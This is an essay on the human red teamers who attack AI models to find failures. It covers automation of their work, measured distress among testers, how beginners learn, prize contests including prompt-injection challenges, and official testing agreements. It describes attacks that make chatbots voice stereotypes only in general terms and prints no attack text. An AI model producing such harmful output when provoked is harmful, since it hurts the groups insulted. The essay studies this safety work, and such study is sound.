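Zhang and colleagues argue that existing automation is designed mainly to reduce the time testers spend. They want tools that make testers better at the job. For example, beginners could train on material that gets gradually more disturbing, and experts could write one good attack and let software produce the variations. Based on the history of content moderation, they worry that employers who automate for speed will expect the remaining staff to work faster without more support.

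They also want testers to keep a say over the work. In their view, concern about distress tends to produce an all-or-nothing choice between people and machines, and removing people also removes meaningful oversight. They would rather have software handle obvious violations and people judge the subtle ones. Software could also turn a distressing photograph into something like a drawing that a tester could still judge.

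The case for sparing people this work is also strong, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge much of it. Manual testing is slow, repetitive and sometimes upsetting, and it may be hardest on members of the groups that a model insults. If a machine can find the same failures, developing a skill is a poor reason to make someone spend the day imitating a harasser.

Some testers also have little say to begin with. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees recalled that by the fifth day of a test, his boss was hinting that the defenders needed to win. Another worked in a red team made up only of part-time interns. A third said managers gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Most of the interviewees' companies offered no formal psychological support.

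The two positions conflict less if testers can choose which tasks to hand over. A tester who finds one subject unbearable could give it to a machine and keep the rest. But however good the software is, this is possible only if the employer lets staff refuse work.

### What the work does to red teamers

The most careful measurements come from a small study in South Korea, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026). Its 20 participants were students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, who face a common prejudice that they are less able. They spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots express that prejudice, and answered psychological questionnaires before and after.

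| Measure | Change | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of being stereotyped | Rose | 0.71 |
| Regard for their own group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Personal self-esteem | No significant change | |
| Positive feelings | No significant change | |

The effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, and researchers usually call 0.8 or more large. Five participants had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart or a feeling of shame. Yet 14 of the 20 said that 45 minutes was too short, and participants said that protecting others like them gave them a sense of agency. A manager who looked only at the distress scores might have stopped work that most participants wanted to continue.

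The study can't show how long the distress lasted, because the second questionnaire came straight after the task. It also had no comparison group that read the same replies without having provoked them. The researchers excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so an employer that screens less carefully might see worse reactions.

In mid-2023, Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed 67 people who moderated, labelled or red-teamed harmful content for a living, and interviewed 22 (*AURA*, 2024). Only nine survey respondents and seven interviewees did any red teaming. Participants described guilt, intrusive thoughts and being constantly on guard, although across the whole survey nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare and sleep was fair to good on average. Everyone had access to professional support such as therapy, but only five of the nine red teamers used it.

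The *AURA* interviews also suggest that the better red teamers were at making a model produce harmful material, the worse they could feel about themselves. One liked working from a prepared list of prompts because he or she hadn't come up with them. Deng and colleagues similarly found that the practitioners they studied were more reluctant to escalate harmful content when they had written the attacker's character in the first person.

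*When Testing AI Tests Us* offers the explanation that acting out harm may affect people differently from seeing it. It cites a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people gave electric shocks to a learner they knew wasn't real. They still showed physical signs of stress, though less when the learner communicated only by text. Most red teaming uses text, so its effects may also be milder. Crowd workers who red-teamed for Anthropic felt positive about their tasks.

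If writing attacks is a large part of the burden on testers, an attacker model could reduce that burden, but the people who review its results may then read more harmful material per hour. A tester whose attacks work 2% of the time sees one harmful reply in 50, while someone who reviews replies flagged by a judge model sees one in two if half the flags are correct. *Locating Risk* (2025) describes a similar shift in data labelling, where machines take the routine tasks and people increasingly get the complex and sensitive content. Content moderators' experience is a further reason for caution. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) compared their distress with that of other workers and mentions possible implications for red teaming.

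Employers can also reduce the burden without automating anything. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) suggests warnings, breaks, the right to opt out and a choice of topics. The training sessions for newcomers in *DAMAGeR* (Nagireddy, Feffer and Baldini, 2025) alternate about 15 minutes of attacking with 15 minutes off.

### Will beginners still learn?

If machines take over the easy attacks, beginners may never get the practice that would make them experts. This is conjecture, since no published study seems to have followed red teamers for years while software took over their routine work.

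Participants in Kim and colleagues' study learned partly by failing. Most got stuck at first, then improved markedly after their first success. A beginner who only reviews a machine's finished attacks would miss the early stage of failed attempts.

On the other hand, a machine's suggestions can serve as worked examples. In the student experiment, attacks that students wrote themselves worked about three times as often in the session with AI help. The students may have learned from the suggestions, but those who still wrote their own attacks may also have been more capable. A better test would take the help away and see whether people who had used it still did better than people who hadn't.

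The skill may also be quick to learn. More than half of Ren and colleagues' participants had been red teaming for less than a year. Matt Fredrikson of Gray Swan told Kahn that an undergraduate with no experience could become "pretty competent" without spending years on it. If he is right, companies could train new attackers fairly quickly.

Local knowledge, such as the receptionist's, would be harder to replace. The booking assistant, rather than automated red teaming, might threaten it, because the receptionist's successor will read far fewer of the patients' messages once the assistant handles them.

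### Contests, alliances and official testing

AI companies still pay for human attackers. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for Gray Swan's October 2026 prompt injection contest. The rules require a person to be in charge of each agent. Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI companies, in which vetted participants sign confidentiality agreements and sometimes attack models without safeguards.

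The relaunched site provides some of the training that people might otherwise get from routine work. It has beginners' challenges between major contests, offers certificates, and invites the best performers to work on real tests. Fredrikson says the community would be shrinking if Gray Swan hadn't worked to keep people involved. The prizes are good evidence that human attacks are valuable now, but weaker evidence that they will stay valuable, because companies can use the attacks people find to train both their models and their automated attackers.

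Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, which Siva Kumar announced in July 2026, gives money to 18 university labs for research of their choice. The University of Washington received $25,000 (Pistorius, 2026), so if the other gifts are similar, all 18 total less than half a million dollars. The alliance also includes a network of specialists in particular languages, regions and types of attack who can join Microsoft's red-teaming work directly. The network is a clearer sign of demand for human testers than the gifts are, but Siva Kumar doesn't say how many specialists Microsoft will use or how much work they will get.

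Governments are also becoming more involved in outside testing. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) announces agreements with US and UK government bodies. The company will work with the US bodies to develop shared frameworks, datasets and procedures for adversarial testing. CSET's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) points to agreements that let the US government evaluate unreleased models from Microsoft, Google and xAI. Outside tests can still be automated, and shared datasets and repeatable procedures suit software particularly well. These agreements could therefore lead to much more independent testing without creating much work for human red teamers.
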